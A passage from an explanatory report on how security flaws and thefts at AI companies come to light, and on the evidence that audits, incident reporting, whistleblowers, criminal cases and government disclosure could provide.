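Flaws that outsiders can see become public much faster. In the same week of July 2024, an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted. Fortune (2024) reported three days later that OpenAI had already fixed the flaw.

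Companies also report other people's misuse of their products sooner than thefts from themselves. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case after two months, and the cases in its September 2026 report after at most about nine months. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion within days, before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own reasons to disclose the intrusion, but when an AI company is the only victim, outsiders may not find out.

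### Where better evidence could come from

Independent audits would do most to settle the claims about security levels. Auditors would need access to internal systems, which Anthropic says RAND's reviewers lacked. They would also need a fixed list of requirements, since two auditors with different ideas of SL3 could grade the same company differently. No US law requires AI companies to undergo such audits, but a House bill from the summer would. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that companies should be required to do more.

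Break-ins by well-intentioned hackers provide some evidence in the meantime. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Claude. RAND associates teams of this size with its lower classes of attacker, so the break-in reflects badly on the security of the systems the researchers reached, but it does not show how well the model weights were protected.

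Companies worry that auditors could leak secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI development, describes technical ways to give auditors or governments specific evidence while keeping weights hidden. Participants thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. That would help an auditor confirm that a company runs the model it claims to run, but a security auditor needs to know who can copy the model.

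Requiring companies to report incidents would shorten the delays. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois probably did not cover even the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the Senate's October bill on reporting by AI contractors had not become law. The 2026 defence authorisation act told the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI. But Mahmood points out that the act sets no deadline for implementing the framework and applies only to direct military contractors, so it may not cover Anthropic, which the department has tried to cut off. A reporting requirement also would not reveal thefts that companies fail to notice.

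Until such duties exist, much of the evidence will depend on employees who talk, as two sources did about the 2023 break-in. Mahmood cites accounts that security staff were discouraged from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and that agreements stopped researchers from criticising their employers' security. Protecting whistleblowers could bring out evidence that no audit would find, although their claims would still need checking.

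Criminal cases give the best evidence about spies because courts test it, but they are slow. Ding began copying Google's documents in 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, began a campaign to steal aviation secrets in about 2013, and a US jury convicted him in 2021. If new cases took as long, a theft that began in 2026 would reach a verdict between about 2030 and 2034. Indictments come sooner, but prosecutors may hold them back while an investigation continues. A handful of cases also could not confirm a count of 20 compromised employees.

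Governments could settle more of the claims than anyone else by declassifying what they know. So far they have released evidence about distillation, the copying of models through public interfaces, and the companies' own logs could support much of it. Two House committees opened a joint inquiry in April into the theft of American AI capabilities, but CyberScoop describes its focus as distillation. Governments have been silent about stolen weights, perhaps because an accusation could reveal how American intelligence found out. Diplomacy alone does not explain the silence, because the White House published its distillation memo three weeks before a planned summit with China, and the agencies issued their advisory in the month Trump was due to host Xi Jinping.
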